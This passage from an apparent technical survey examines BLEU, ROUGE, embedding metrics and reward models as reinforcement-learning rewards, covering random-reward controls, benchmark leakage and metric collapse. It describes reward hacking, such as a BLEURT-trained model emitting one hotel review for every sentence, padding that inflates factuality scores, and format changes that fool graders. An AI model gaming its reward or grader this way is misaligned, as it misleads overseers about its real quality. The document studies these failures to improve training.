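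BLEU also had the highest share of supported claims on all three sets. On FreshQA, 64 per cent of its claims were supported, compared with 56 per cent for the reward model.

However, VeriScore does not check whether an answer is right. One question asked for the age of the world's oldest living person. The BLEU-trained model gave Kane Tanaka, describing her as still alive in October 2023, although she had died the year before. The answer added that she had lived through two world wars and seen many technological changes. VeriScore found support for at least 13 of its 19 claims, which gives a score of at least 0.81 with K = 4. The SFT model made the same mistake in fewer words and would score 0.55, with three of seven claims supported. Some of BLEU's advantage may therefore come from safe, true remarks around the answer.

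Two people judged 120 pairs of answers from two versions of the larger Qwen model, one trained on BLEU and the other on the reward model. They did not know which version had written each answer, and Chang and colleagues removed openers such as "Certainly!" that would have revealed this. One person rated the BLEU answer at least as good in 67.5 per cent of pairs, and the other in 52.5 per cent.

These figures count ties in BLEU's favour, so the second person preferred the reward model's answer in 47.5 per cent of pairs. With 120 pairs, sampling error alone is about nine points either way. The two raters agreed with each other only moderately, with a kappa of 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They were also co-authors of the paper, though they had no part in setting up the test. The result makes a large disadvantage for BLEU unlikely but can't establish that the two rewards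 are equal. The test also didn't include ratings of the SFT models.

### Why BLEU might work here

The starting model is part of the explanation. Qwen2.5 already writes fluent text, so its sampled answers differ mainly in content, layout and whether they do what the user asked. In one of the paper's examples, the untrained model answered a request for headlines about bio-energy with Python code and some Korean. Any sensible answer would share more words with the reference, so BLEU scores can easily separate it from a response like that.

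BLEU scores also reflect some facts and formatting. When a user asked for the world population in 2000 in both Ukrainian and English, the better answer matched the reference's two language headings and its figure of 6.1 billion, and scored 0.18 against the other answer's 0.10. Another prompt asked whether some financial advice was fraudulent and required the answer in JSON. Both answers were yes, but the one in JSON scored about three times as high as the one in plain prose. There are few ways to write a given name, number or formatting mark, so a correct answer has to share them with a correct reference, but it can word its explanations in many ways.

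BLEU needs both of its parts in this setting, since neither n-gram precision nor the brevity penalty alone agreed well with human choices.

The choice of prompts was just as important. In a smaller experiment, Chang and colleagues trained the larger Qwen model on 1,000 prompts selected in different ways:

| Prompts | Average score |
|---|---|
| Lowest BLEU before training | 45.3 |
| Random | 40.7 |
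| Middling BLEU | 38.8 |
| Highest BLEU before training | 33.4 |

Training on the prompts with the highest BLEU left the model slightly below its starting score of 34.3. This may be because its answers to these prompts were already close to the references, so the remaining differences in BLEU came mostly from wording, and GRPO magnified them by dividing by the standard deviation.

Training was also short, a single pass over a few thousand prompts, so the results can't rule out a decline with longer training. Going from 1,000 to 5,000 hard prompts raised the reward model's score from 44.1 to 45.9, while BLEU's fell from 45.3 to 44.6. These differences are small and could be noise, but they are consistent with BLEU producing easy gains early and little improvement after that.

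### Where good references come from

The argument depends largely on the quality of the references, and the best model's answers are not necessarily the best references. Chang and colleagues repeated the 1,000-prompt experiment with references from different sources. The original Tulu 3 answers gave the best result, 45.3, and combining five sources gave 44.2. Claude's answers gave 42.4, and Gemini's gave 34.6, almost exactly the model's starting score.

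Length is probably the cause again. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, while the training set-up cut off the model's answers at 512. Against a reference of average length, even a 512-token answer would lose about a quarter of its score to the brevity penalty, since e^(1 − 670/512) is 0.73. A developer who chose the reference writer by leaderboard rank would have wasted the training run.

The references needn't come from a much stronger model, so critics would be only partly right to say that the method just copies one. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the references, the Qwen model reached 41.9, slightly above the 40.1 that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct itself scores on the same benchmarks. References are also cheap. Claude's answers to all 50,000 prompts cost $237, or about half a cent each.

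More seriously, human preferences still enter the process. Companies train models such as Claude and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on human judgements before release, and the models' answers reflect those judgements. Using these answers as BLEU references lets a developer benefit from that work without collecting new preferences, which is useful to anyone with a small budget. It doesn't show that alignment could do without preference data. It also offers little help to a developer at the frontier, because no better model exists to write the references.

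### Other groups' results

Other researchers have had less success with BLEU. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* trained three models on 10,000 random prompts, with references from GPT-4o-mini, and averaged the results over five benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6 | 11.6 | 40.9 |
| SFT | 26.7 | 36.3 | 43.1 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 | 39.4 |
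| GRPO with a reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 | 44.3 |
| GRPO with keywords and style | 31.1 | 39.8 | 46.3 |

Training on BLEU gave worse results than both SFT and the reward model every time, and it left Llama worse than before training. A judge's taste can't explain some of Llama's losses, because its score also fell from 76.8 to 69.2 on IFEval, where a program checks whether answers obey instructions such as a required format.

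The two groups' results conflict less than their conclusions do. The prompts here were random, and Chang and colleagues had also found BLEU much weaker on random prompts than on hard ones. SFT made three passes through the data while GRPO made one, and in BLEUBERI too, longer SFT overtook BLEU on both Qwen models. Llama's developer had already fully trained it for conversation, so it made fewer of the gross errors that BLEU is good at catching. Together, the experiments suggest that training on BLEU can bring a base model most of the way to decent behaviour but does little to improve a model already well trained for conversation.

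The reward in the last row also compares answers with references, but it ignores most of the words. A language model first lists the points that a good answer must cover, then picks keywords for each point from the reference. These keywords make up about 15 per cent of the text. For each point, with K_z for the sequence of keywords in the reference and K_y for the sequence in the answer, the score is

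$$\frac{\text{LCS}(K_z, K_y)}{\max(|K_z|,\,|K_y|)}$$

where LCS means the same as in ROUGE-L. The full reward averages these scores over the points and combines them with simple checks of length and layout. It beat the reward model on all three starting models, which suggests that the references held more useful information than BLEU could extract. PrefBERT, the small scorer that Li and colleagues trained on ratings, likewise gets more out of a reference than ROUGE does.

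The result depended on the exact formula. When the researchers replaced it with the simple share of keywords that appear in the answer, the smaller Qwen model's average fell from 31.1 to 17.8, because the model learned to write excessively long answers to include more keywords. ROUGE recall has the same weakness. The original formula divides by the longer of the two sequences, so extra keywords can lower the score.

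In the paper's measurements, BLEU shortened training by only about 7 per cent. A step took 122.4 seconds with BLEU and 131.6 with an 8-billion-parameter reward model.

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) tested the models released by Chang and colleagues. Across four benchmarks of conversation and creative writing, the larger Qwen model averaged 19.7 and the Llama model 11.6. The paper's own models, trained from the same base models with a reward model, averaged 30.2 and 24.0. Those models also plan before they answer and were trained on different data, so the reward may explain only part of the gap.

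Speech models provide more favourable evidence. Besides the question-answering experiment described earlier, Elmakies and colleagues trained models to translate spoken English into written German. SFT lowered the larger model's BLEU from 32.5 to 31.6, while GRPO with BLEU as the reward raised it to 35.1. Translation suits the method because a sentence has fewer acceptable translations than a chat prompt has acceptable answers, and the references are reliable. But the models were evaluated with BLEU, the same score they were trained on, and the other measures were also similarity scores.

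### Rewards from embeddings

Good references can also support an embedding reward. Chang and colleagues tried BERTScore with five references per prompt, and it reached an average of 44.2, the same as BLEU with five references.

Pappone and colleagues found a clearer advantage for embeddings in their September 2025 experiment with Italian medical-school entrance questions. They trained their model on 28 textbooks, then on tutors' explanations, and then with GRPO for 1,000 steps, generating six explanations per question. The reward combined similarity to the tutor's explanation with points for the right answer, the right format and writing out some reasoning first.

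A model trained on the textbooks without reinforcement learning had an Elo rating of 1504. The ROUGE-L version reached only 1507, and the embedding version 1554. However, language models made all the comparisons. The company that commissioned the research uses language models to produce explanations, so having its own tutors rate the outputs would have been a natural next step.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, used an embedding reward to teach a model Tibetan. Developers who fine-tune a model on a language with little data often find that it gets worse at the languages it already knew. Zhang and colleagues blame SFT for this, because it forces the model to reproduce a narrow set of texts word for word. They gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model a short course of SFT on 5,000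 examples, then switched to GRPO with a reward based on the cosine s between the answer and the reference:

$$R_{\text{sim}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \le \tau \\[4pt] \dfrac{s-\tau}{1-\tau} & \text{if } s > \tau \end{cases}$$

The threshold τ is roughly the similarity that the model reaches after the short SFT stage. Answers below it earn nothing, so the model gets no credit for being vaguely on topic. Above the threshold, GRPO's normalisation within each group cancels the effect of rescaling the similarity score on its own. The rescaling still changes how much similarity counts relative to the other part of the reward, a point for writing only in the right language.

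The full reward is 1.5 times R_sim plus this language point. Without the language check, the model often mixed Tibetan and Chinese, since a multilingual embedding gives similar vectors to text with the same meaning in either language. The check only adds a bonus, though Zhang and colleagues call it a hard constraint. A mixed-language answer with an R_sim of 0.9 gets a reward of 1.35, more than the 1.3 for a purely Tibetan answer with an R_sim of 0.2.

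They compared the result with SFT on all the data. GPT-5.2 chose between the two models' outputs, and CMRC, a Chinese reading test, measured how much the models had forgotten.

| Task and training | Overlap with reference | Embedding similarity | Preferred by GPT-5.2 | Chinese reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, SFT | 0.60 | 0.83 | 59.2% | 41.8 |
| Translation, embedding reward | 0.45 | 0.72 | 33.5% | 47.0 |
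| Headlines, SFT | 0.31 | 0.65 | 35.1% | 44.2 |
| Headlines, embedding reward | 0.25 | 0.64 | 51.2% | 45.1 |

Overlap here means BLEU for translation and ROUGE-L for headlines. SFT clearly did better at translation, even on embedding similarity, the kind of score the other model was trained to raise. The embedding reward did better on headlines, where many different answers can be good. It also preserved more of the model's Chinese after translation training, but it did not eliminate forgetting, although the paper's title suggests it did. The model's average prediction loss on Chinese text rose by 0.24 with the embedding reward and 0.64 with SFT. SFT ran for three passes at a learning rate 40 times as high, which may account for some of the difference.

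Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the embedding reward with BLEU for translation, while keeping the language check. Embedding similarity fell from 0.72 to 0.64. This is weak evidence about which reward produces better translations, because the comparison again used the kind of score that one of the two models had trained on.

A threshold also doesn't solve the problem of reversed meanings. With τ at 0.56, a sentence that means the opposite of the reference but has a cosine similarity of 0.96 to it would still get an R_sim of 0.91.

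The radiology study by Gulluk, Van Puyvelde and colleagues (2026), in *SDR*, is more convincing on this point because it used separate measures of medical content. The task was to write a report on a chest X-ray. Such reports list findings in no fixed order, so Gulluk and colleagues embedded each sentence separately and matched it with the closest sentence in the other report. With a_i for the n sentences of the model's report and b_j for the m sentences of the reference, one version of the distance is

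$$D = \frac{1}{2}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min_j d(a_i,b_j) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_j \min_i d(a_i,b_j)\Big), \qquad d = \frac{1-\cos}{2}$$

and the reward is 1 − D. This is close to what BERTScore does with tokens. The first sum penalises findings that the reference does not support, and the second penalises findings that the model left out.

Across three models and two datasets, GRPO with this family of rewards beat both SFT and a reward for exact matches. BERTScore rose by an average of 6.8 per cent in relative terms, as expected with an embedding reward. Two clinical measures also rose, by 7.8 and 4.5 per cent. One compares the medical findings and the relations between them, and the other compares which conditions each report records. Both still depend on the reference report and don't replace a radiologist's reading. But they do show that training on similarity improved the reports' medical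 content, at least in a field where experts write the references and reports use a limited vocabulary.

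## The case that the starting model matters more than the score

A model can improve while training on a score without learning much from it. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own samples, so it tends to make the answers the model already favours more common, which improves the output if those answers are good. Some researchers think this explains much of the improvement that papers attribute to their rewards. If they are right, improvement over the starting model is weak evidence that BLEU, ROUGE or any other proxy is a good reward, because a useless score might have produced a similar gain.

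### A constant reward that matched BLEU

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) further trained a German–English translation model with a policy gradient, using BLEU as the reward. Its BLEU on a test set rose from 30.31 to 30.73. They then repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, and BLEU rose to 30.72, which is only 0.01 points lower than with BLEU as the reward.

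In theory a constant reward should do nothing, because the average update is zero, by the same algebra that makes a baseline harmless. But each update raises the probability of whatever the model has just sampled, and a model mostly samples outputs that are already probable. In the earlier example, the model gives the correct drug sentence a probability of 90 per cent and the false one 10 per cent. About nine updates in ten favour the correct sentence. The tenth favours the false one and shifts the balance nine times as far, so the effects cancel on average. But in any single run there is about a 59 per cent chance that the first five samples are all correct, which makes the correct sentence even more probable. If the starting probabilities were reversed, the false sentence would probably become more probable instead.

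Choshen and colleagues call this the peakiness effect. In the BLEU run, the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next words, fell from 3.45 to 2.82. Making the top word more likely does not by itself change a translation that uses the top word at each step, but in both runs some correct words also moved from second place to first.

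Words further down the ranking seldom got that far. To see why, Choshen and colleagues simulated choosing a single word from a vocabulary of 30,715, starting from a real model's probabilities. The right word earned a reward of 2, the ten words that were most likely at the start earned 1, and all others earned nothing. Within 100,000 steps, the right word became the most likely only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps.

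Policy-gradient training can reinforce only the words the model samples. A word with a probability of 0.1 per cent has a 2 per cent chance of appearing in 20 draws, and meanwhile training keeps rewarding mediocre words that are more probable. This matters in practice because when the real translation model did not rank the right word first, it ranked that word fourth or lower about half the time.

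But the gain of 0.4 points is very small. The model had already learned from the same collection of translations by imitation, so there may have been little left for it to learn from BLEU. A fairer test would reward the model for something it had not already learned.

### Larger differences on unfamiliar text

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) ran that test in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. They trained one model further on the kind of text it had already been trained on, and adapted another from WMT15, a general translation dataset, to IWSLT14, a collection of translated talks. The table gives BLEU on the talks, and its last column shows how much the average probability of the model's top word rose in the second experiment.

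| Training | Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Rise in top word's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 34.12 | 20.35 | – |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 | 115% |
| BLEU, plain policy gradient | 34.24 | 22.62 | 89% |
| BLEU, average score as baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 | 95% |
| BLEU, minimum risk training | 34.68 | 27.08 | 104% |

On familiar text nothing made much difference, as in the earlier experiment. On unfamiliar text, the constant reward made the model more peaked than any version of the BLEU reward did, but translation did not improve. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth produced a gain of only 0.09 points. Peakiness therefore can't explain the gains of up to 6.7 points with the BLEU reward.

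The two papers also report different results for training techniques. Choshen and colleagues found that their model stopped learning when they subtracted a constant from the reward to bring its expected value to zero. They also proved that minimum risk training, as usually implemented, can settle on a policy that does not maximise the expected score. Kiegeland and Kreutzer subtracted a running average of past scores, which added almost two points on unfamiliar text. They found that minimum risk training worked best. Both methods can push the model away from poor translations.

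Training could also lift correct words out of the lowest ranks. More of them rose when Kiegeland and Kreutzer made the model sample unlikely words more often during training. This didn't always help translation quality. On unfamiliar text, it lowered BLEU from 22.62 to 21.58, while sampling unlikely words less often raised it to 23.82.

These results show that a model can learn real information from a reward through policy gradient training. They are weaker evidence about output quality, because BLEU was both the training score and the only measure of success. Ordinary fine-tuning on the references also reached 29.38 BLEU, higher than training with any of the rewards.

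### Random rewards that improved mathematics

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward, so a constant reward has no effect, and they assigned rewards by coin flip instead. They also tried rewarding only wrong answers, and rewarding any answer that the model put in a box, as its instructions required. Before training, the model correctly answered 49.4 per cent of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500.

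| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A common but wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

A developer who had tried only the third reward might have concluded it was good. With the same rewards, Llama models and OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, mostly stayed about the same or got worse. They improved clearly only with more informative rewards.

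Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before training, it did so in 65 per cent of them, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It got 60.9 per cent of those answers right and a much smaller share of the rest. Training raised the share of answers with code above 90 per cent, even with random rewards. On average across the rewards, 58 per cent of the improvement came from problems where the model switched from plain language to code.

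Shao and colleagues could also switch the habit on without training. When they made every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", the Qwen model's accuracy rose by 15 points, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's fell by 21.6. Code doesn't explain everything, though. When they withheld the reward from any answer containing Python, the reward for boxed answers stopped helping, but the reward for wrong answers still helped on MATH-500.

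*Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that Llama can benefit from such rewards too, on two reasoning tasks that already suited it. So the effect seems to depend on how well the task suits the model, and the benchmark most researchers were using happened to suit Qwen.

### Competing explanations

Coin-flip rewards favour no answer on average, so something else in the training must provide a direction. Shao and colleagues point to GRPO's clipping, which ignores further pushes in the same direction once a token's probability has moved by more than, say, 20 per cent of its previous value. After that, the token can only be pushed back towards where it started. A token with a probability of 85 per cent can fall that far but can't rise that far, because that would take it to 102 per cent. Clipping therefore blocks only downward pushes on it, so tokens that were likely to begin with tend to gain probability.

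When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved accuracy. But Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, used the same main settings and found that random rewards often raised accuracy without clipping and sometimes lowered it with clipping. Clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens in their runs, which they argue is too few to provide a useful signal. Shao and colleagues also noticed that runs without clipping varied widely, so a handful of runs isn't enough to establish either result.

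In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen had already seen the problems in the MATH-500 benchmark. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each problem, and it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases. Llama-3.1-8B did so in 3.8 per cent. On a newer benchmark, both rates were zero. They then generated new arithmetic problems, on which correct rewards brought steady progress and random rewards did not.

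The first of these results is strong evidence that the benchmark had leaked. The second is less conclusive, because long sums differ from competition problems in ways other than being new, and because the correct reward gave partial credit for near misses while the random one was all or nothing. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also favours memorisation as the explanation, and looks for the network layers where random rewards activate it.

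Chen and colleagues think that leaked answers are not the main cause of the gains from random rewards. A version of Llama trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model also gained from random rewards. Its score rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent in 100 steps, before training without clipping became unstable. A small Qwen model that had probably seen the benchmark gained much less. However, the original Llama and the stronger reasoning model both showed signs of having seen MATH-500, so this comparison doesn't rule out memorisation.

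Their theory is that random rewards do less damage to a model that is usually right. If n of the G answers in a group are correct, the expected loss of useful signal, compared with a perfect reward, is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n\,(G-n)}{G}$$

When n of G answers are correct, the signal lost to random rewards averages n(G − n)/G. With 16 answers, this loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But a perfect reward provides the same amount of signal in each case, so random rewards lose all of it on average. The formula helps explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why their accuracy rises.

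Part of the gain may come from format and prompting rather than better answers. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with the scores in official releases and standardised tests. Most of the papers had understated how good the models were before training, for example because the prompts were poor or the grading program missed correct answers. Some trained models did worse than their starting models did when properly tested. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 result by 19.4 per cent with no training.

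In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured this problem in models that other groups had trained with correct rewards. Many grading programs look for the answer in a box. On one set of science questions, training raised accuracy by 30.6 points when graded by such a program, but by 9.8 points when graded by one that also recognised answers in ordinary sentences. Across four pairs of models with 7 billion parameters, 82 per cent of the gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics came from changes in where the models wrote their answers. In a larger pair trained with a different recipe, almost none of the gain did.

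These explanations can overlap, since a model may recall an answer, write it as code and put it in a box. None of them involves the random reward teaching the model mathematics. In the February 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues accept that large gains from random rewards on Qwen need not reflect a real improvement in ability.

### The random control in BLEUBERI

Chang and colleagues trained Qwen models in BLEUBERI, so their results could have had the same flaw. They checked by training two of the models with GRPO on rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1. These are the averages over the same four benchmarks as before:

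| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 |

On the larger model, random rewards added one point and BLEU added 10.3. On the smaller 3B model, random rewards lowered MT-Bench from 61.0 to 52.7 and WildBench from 49.1 to 41.7. BLEU beat random rewards by similar margins, 9.3 points on the larger model and 8.0 on the 3B model, but its gain over the starting model was much smaller on the 3B model. Chang and colleagues conclude that BLEU's gains are not trivial, and the comparison with random rewards supports this. Sharpening alone does not teach Qwen to follow instructions, perhaps because its usual answers to these prompts were poor.

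The same reward can still bring out different habits in different starting models. The habit of opening answers with "Certainly!" after BLEU training was even stronger in the 3B Qwen model, at 51.6 per cent of answers, but was rare in Llama.

### What a cheap reward has to beat

A claim that a proxy reward improves a model needs at least a random-reward control, with the same model, prompts, training method and number of steps. The gain over that control estimates the score's contribution better than the gain over the starting model does. In methods that don't subtract an average reward, a constant reward serves the same purpose. Training on random rewards gives erratic results, so both the control and the proxy reward need several runs.

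A random control cannot show which part of the score was useful. A model trained on BLEU might beat one trained on noise just by learning to write answers of a sensible length in the right language. Shao and colleagues recommend a format reward as a second baseline. For similarity scores, a stricter control would be to score each answer against the reference for a different prompt. This would keep the references' usual length and style but remove information about what a good answer to the prompt contains. The main BLEUBERI experiments include neither the format reward nor the mismatched references.

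The starting model also needs a good prompt and a grader that can parse its answers. Otherwise, gains that only make up for a flawed test will be credited to training. The comparison should cover more than one family of models, on questions that none of them could have memorised. Chang and colleagues trained a Llama model on BLEU, but without a random-reward control. Its average rose by 3.1 points, a smaller change than the 4.3-point drop that random rewards caused in the smaller Qwen model, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from BLEU.

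## Does agreement with people make a metric safe to optimise?

Before training on BLEU, Chang and colleagues checked how often it agreed with human preferences. This is a sensible precaution, since a score that often disagrees with people is unlikely to train a good model. But the check covers only existing text, and during training the model may write kinds of sentence that no rater has seen. A metric can score a few of these far too highly even if it agrees with people about nearly everything they have rated. If the model writes one of those sentences, training makes that kind more common.

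### One hotel review for every sentence

Translation researchers encountered this problem in 2023. Learned metrics such as BLEURT and COMET agreed with human ratings better than BLEU did, so they looked like better rewards too. To test this, Yan and colleagues trained translation models by imitation in six language directions, then used minimum risk training to optimise each model for a single metric.

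Besides BLEU, they used six scores that depend on neural networks. BERTScore compares token vectors, and BARTScore uses the probability that a text-generating network assigns to one text given another. BLEURT, COMET and UniTE predict human ratings. UniTE counts twice because they ran it with and without the source sentence.

The table gives the English-to-German results at the point where the score used in training peaked. A fall of more than 100 per cent means the score dropped below zero.

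| Score used in training | Change in that score | Change in BLEU | Change in BERTScore | Change in COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | +13% | −15% | −3% | +13% |
| UniTE without the source | +19% | −32% | −12% | +3% |
| UniTE with the source | +22% | −39% | −15% | −4% |
| BLEURT | +15% | −100% | −107% | −435% |
| BARTScore | +92% | −100% | −177% | −574% |

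The model trained on BLEURT had stopped translating. For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, it wrote the same clumsy German hotel review, which praises the location and the staff and contains a word that doesn't exist. It wrote a version that differs by one capital letter another 386 times, so the two versions make up 36 per cent of the output. BLEURT scored this review 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a", and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you."

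Yan and colleagues call such a text a universal translation. BARTScore had them too. When a model was trained to translate German into English with BARTScore as the reward, its most common outputs were long strings of "Mallorca!"

Training on BERTScore or COMET did not cause a collapse. BERTScore and BLEU each hardly changed when used as the reward, which is unsurprising for BLEU because Yan and colleagues had already chosen the starting models by BLEU score. Training on COMET lowered BLEU in all six translation directions, by 3 to 15 per cent. Yan and colleagues suggest that these translations kept the meaning of the reference but changed the words. That is plausible, since UniTE rose as well, but COMET and UniTE build on the same pretrained network and could miss the same errors. No people rated the translations, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't reveal a flaw shared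 by all the metrics.

Training on human ratings did not protect BLEURT. BERTScore, which learns nothing from human ratings, held up much better as a reward.

### Why BLEURT failed, and two repairs

The collapse depended on the target language. When the models translated into English, training on BLEURT raised COMET and UniTE in all three directions. When they translated from English, it lowered BLEU by 100 per cent for German, 97 per cent for Chinese and 51 per cent for Finnish. A researcher who trained models only to translate into English would have found little wrong with BLEURT.

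Yan and colleagues trace the hotel review to the training data. The English–German corpus contains many hotel reviews, with sentences such as "The room was clean and comfortable", so the translation model could easily produce another. BLEURT was also trained on examples from translation corpora and many more that a program generated from them, and Yan and colleagues think this made it score such sentences too highly. For BARTScore they blame the design, because a score based on how easily a network generates a text tends to be higher for easy text, such as a repeated word. Both explanations fit the outputs, but they did not retrain either metric to confirm them.

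The length of training probably mattered too. The English–German model trained on BLEURT reached its highest BLEURT score after 5,750 steps, while the one trained on COMET peaked after 550. Yan and colleagues kept the highest-scoring version of each model, so if a metric had a large flaw to exploit, the score could keep rising long after the other runs had levelled off. Before the BLEURT run collapsed, its COMET and UniTE scores were rising, and a developer who stopped there might have concluded that BLEURT was a good reward.

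One repair was to combine the BLEURT loss with the ordinary imitation (likelihood) loss, as Paulus and colleagues had done with ROUGE. A model that writes a hotel review for every source sentence gives the real references a very low probability, so its imitation loss is high. The best results came from giving the BLEURT loss a weight of 0.4 or 0.6 and the imitation loss the rest. BLEU and BERTScore then stayed about level, and the metrics trained on human ratings rose.

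The other fix was to train on two metrics at once. A hotel review can get a high BLEURT score against any reference, but its BERTScore is low, so the combined score doesn't favour it. Combining BLEURT with either BERTScore or COMET prevented the collapse. The combination with COMET also raised COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5 per cent.

Yan and colleagues confirmed the repair by measuring the entropy of the output, which is higher when a model repeats itself less. Both combined rewards reached 11.55, the entropy of 3,003 sentences that are all different (log₂ 3,003). Training on BLEURT alone gave 6.58, equivalent to about 96 equally common sentences. This shows that the repetition stopped, but the evidence that translation improved still comes from automatic scores. Combining metrics works only if they have different flaws.

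### Agreement on which texts?

A metric's agreement with people depends partly on the texts used to measure it. In *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, Huang and Baldwin (2023) searched for small changes to German–English translations that lowered BERTScore, BLEURT or COMET by more than one standard deviation. They then collected human ratings of 2,800 original translations and 2,800 altered ones.

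In one example, changing "a large pot" to "a large casserole" lowered the COMET score by 2.4 standard deviations but the human rating by only 0.95. The metrics usually agreed less with human ratings on the altered translations, and the drop was largest for translations from 2022, which were better to begin with. On this set, two of the methods for altering text lowered COMET's correlation with human ratings by more than 0.4 and BLEURT's by more than 0.2. Some of the drop is due to selection, since Huang and Baldwin kept only changes that the metric had penalised heavily. Even so, a policy in training constantly makes small changes to its own wording, and the metric has to score them correctly.

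Reward models have the same problem. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models on different mixtures of answers from the policy they later trained and from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of ranked answers. They used a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgement throughout. Accuracy here means the share of answer pairs that a reward model ranks in the same order as ArmoRM.

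Of the five reward models, the one trained without any of the policy's answers was the most accurate on UltraFeedback, at 76 per cent, but the least accurate on the policy's own answers, at 59 per cent. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this pattern trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

Developers therefore need to measure a metric's agreement with people on samples from the model in training, and again as the model changes. ROUGE's agreement with labellers fell to chance level once the summaries came from a better model. *Mending the Holes* (2026) reports that flaws in MetricX, a newer translation metric, still lead to reward hacking.

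### Accurate scores that teach slowly

Even perfect agreement would not guarantee good training. Accuracy depends only on the order in which a score ranks answers, while a policy gradient also depends on how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues measure this separation by the reward variance:

$$\text{Var}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(y)-\bar r)^2\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(y)-r(y'))^2\big]$$

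where r̄ is the policy's average reward. The second form is half the average squared difference between the scores of two sampled answers. Only answers that the policy is likely to write have much effect on it.

Suppose again that a model gives the correct drug sentence a 90 per cent probability and the false one 10 per cent. A scorer that gave the correct sentence 0.50 and the false one 0.49 would have perfect accuracy, but its reward variance would be 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.01², or 0.000009. The variance for ROUGE-L, which gives the correct sentence 0.17 and the false one 0.91, is 0.05.

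Razin and colleagues prove that the time a policy gradient needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\text{Var}[r]^{-1/3}$$

with the variance taken at the start of training. The variance is about 5,500 times smaller for the perfect scorer than for ROUGE, so the minimum time is about 18 times as long. ROUGE would train the model much faster, though towards the false sentence.

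GRPO would cancel the difference in this example because it divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. When all the rewards in a group are equal, the standard deviation is zero, so GRPO can't divide by it. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains that the usual practice is then to set every advantage in the group to zero, so the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. They used RLOO, a policy gradient method that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers sampled for the same prompt. They trained with the five reward models, ArmoRM, and a version of ArmoRM that kept its ranking but had smaller gaps between scores. They first put all seven rewards on a common scale. The table shows five of the seven.

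| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained half on the policy's answers | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on none of the policy's answers | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The version with smaller gaps improved the policy more slowly than less accurate reward models did, even though ArmoRM was the measure of success. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on ArmoRM directly. With longer training, the gains from imperfect rewards levelled off sooner and could reverse.

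After one pass, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the improvement in ArmoRM's score. Accuracy on the policy's answers correlated at −0.28, and an average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. These correlations come from only six rewards: the five reward models and the version of ArmoRM with smaller gaps. Razin and colleagues point out that the negative correlation partly reflects the inclusion of that version.

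A reward model with high variance can still be hacked. In a second experiment, with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and training on it raised its own score the most. But it was also inaccurate, so the policy's ArmoRM score did not rise as much. Variance affects how fast training changes the policy, but whether those changes are useful depends on accuracy. For best-of-n selection, the size of the gaps between reward scores doesn't matter, and a perfectly accurate reward is always the best choice. Agreement with people is therefore a better guide when choosing a reward for selection than for training.

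### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

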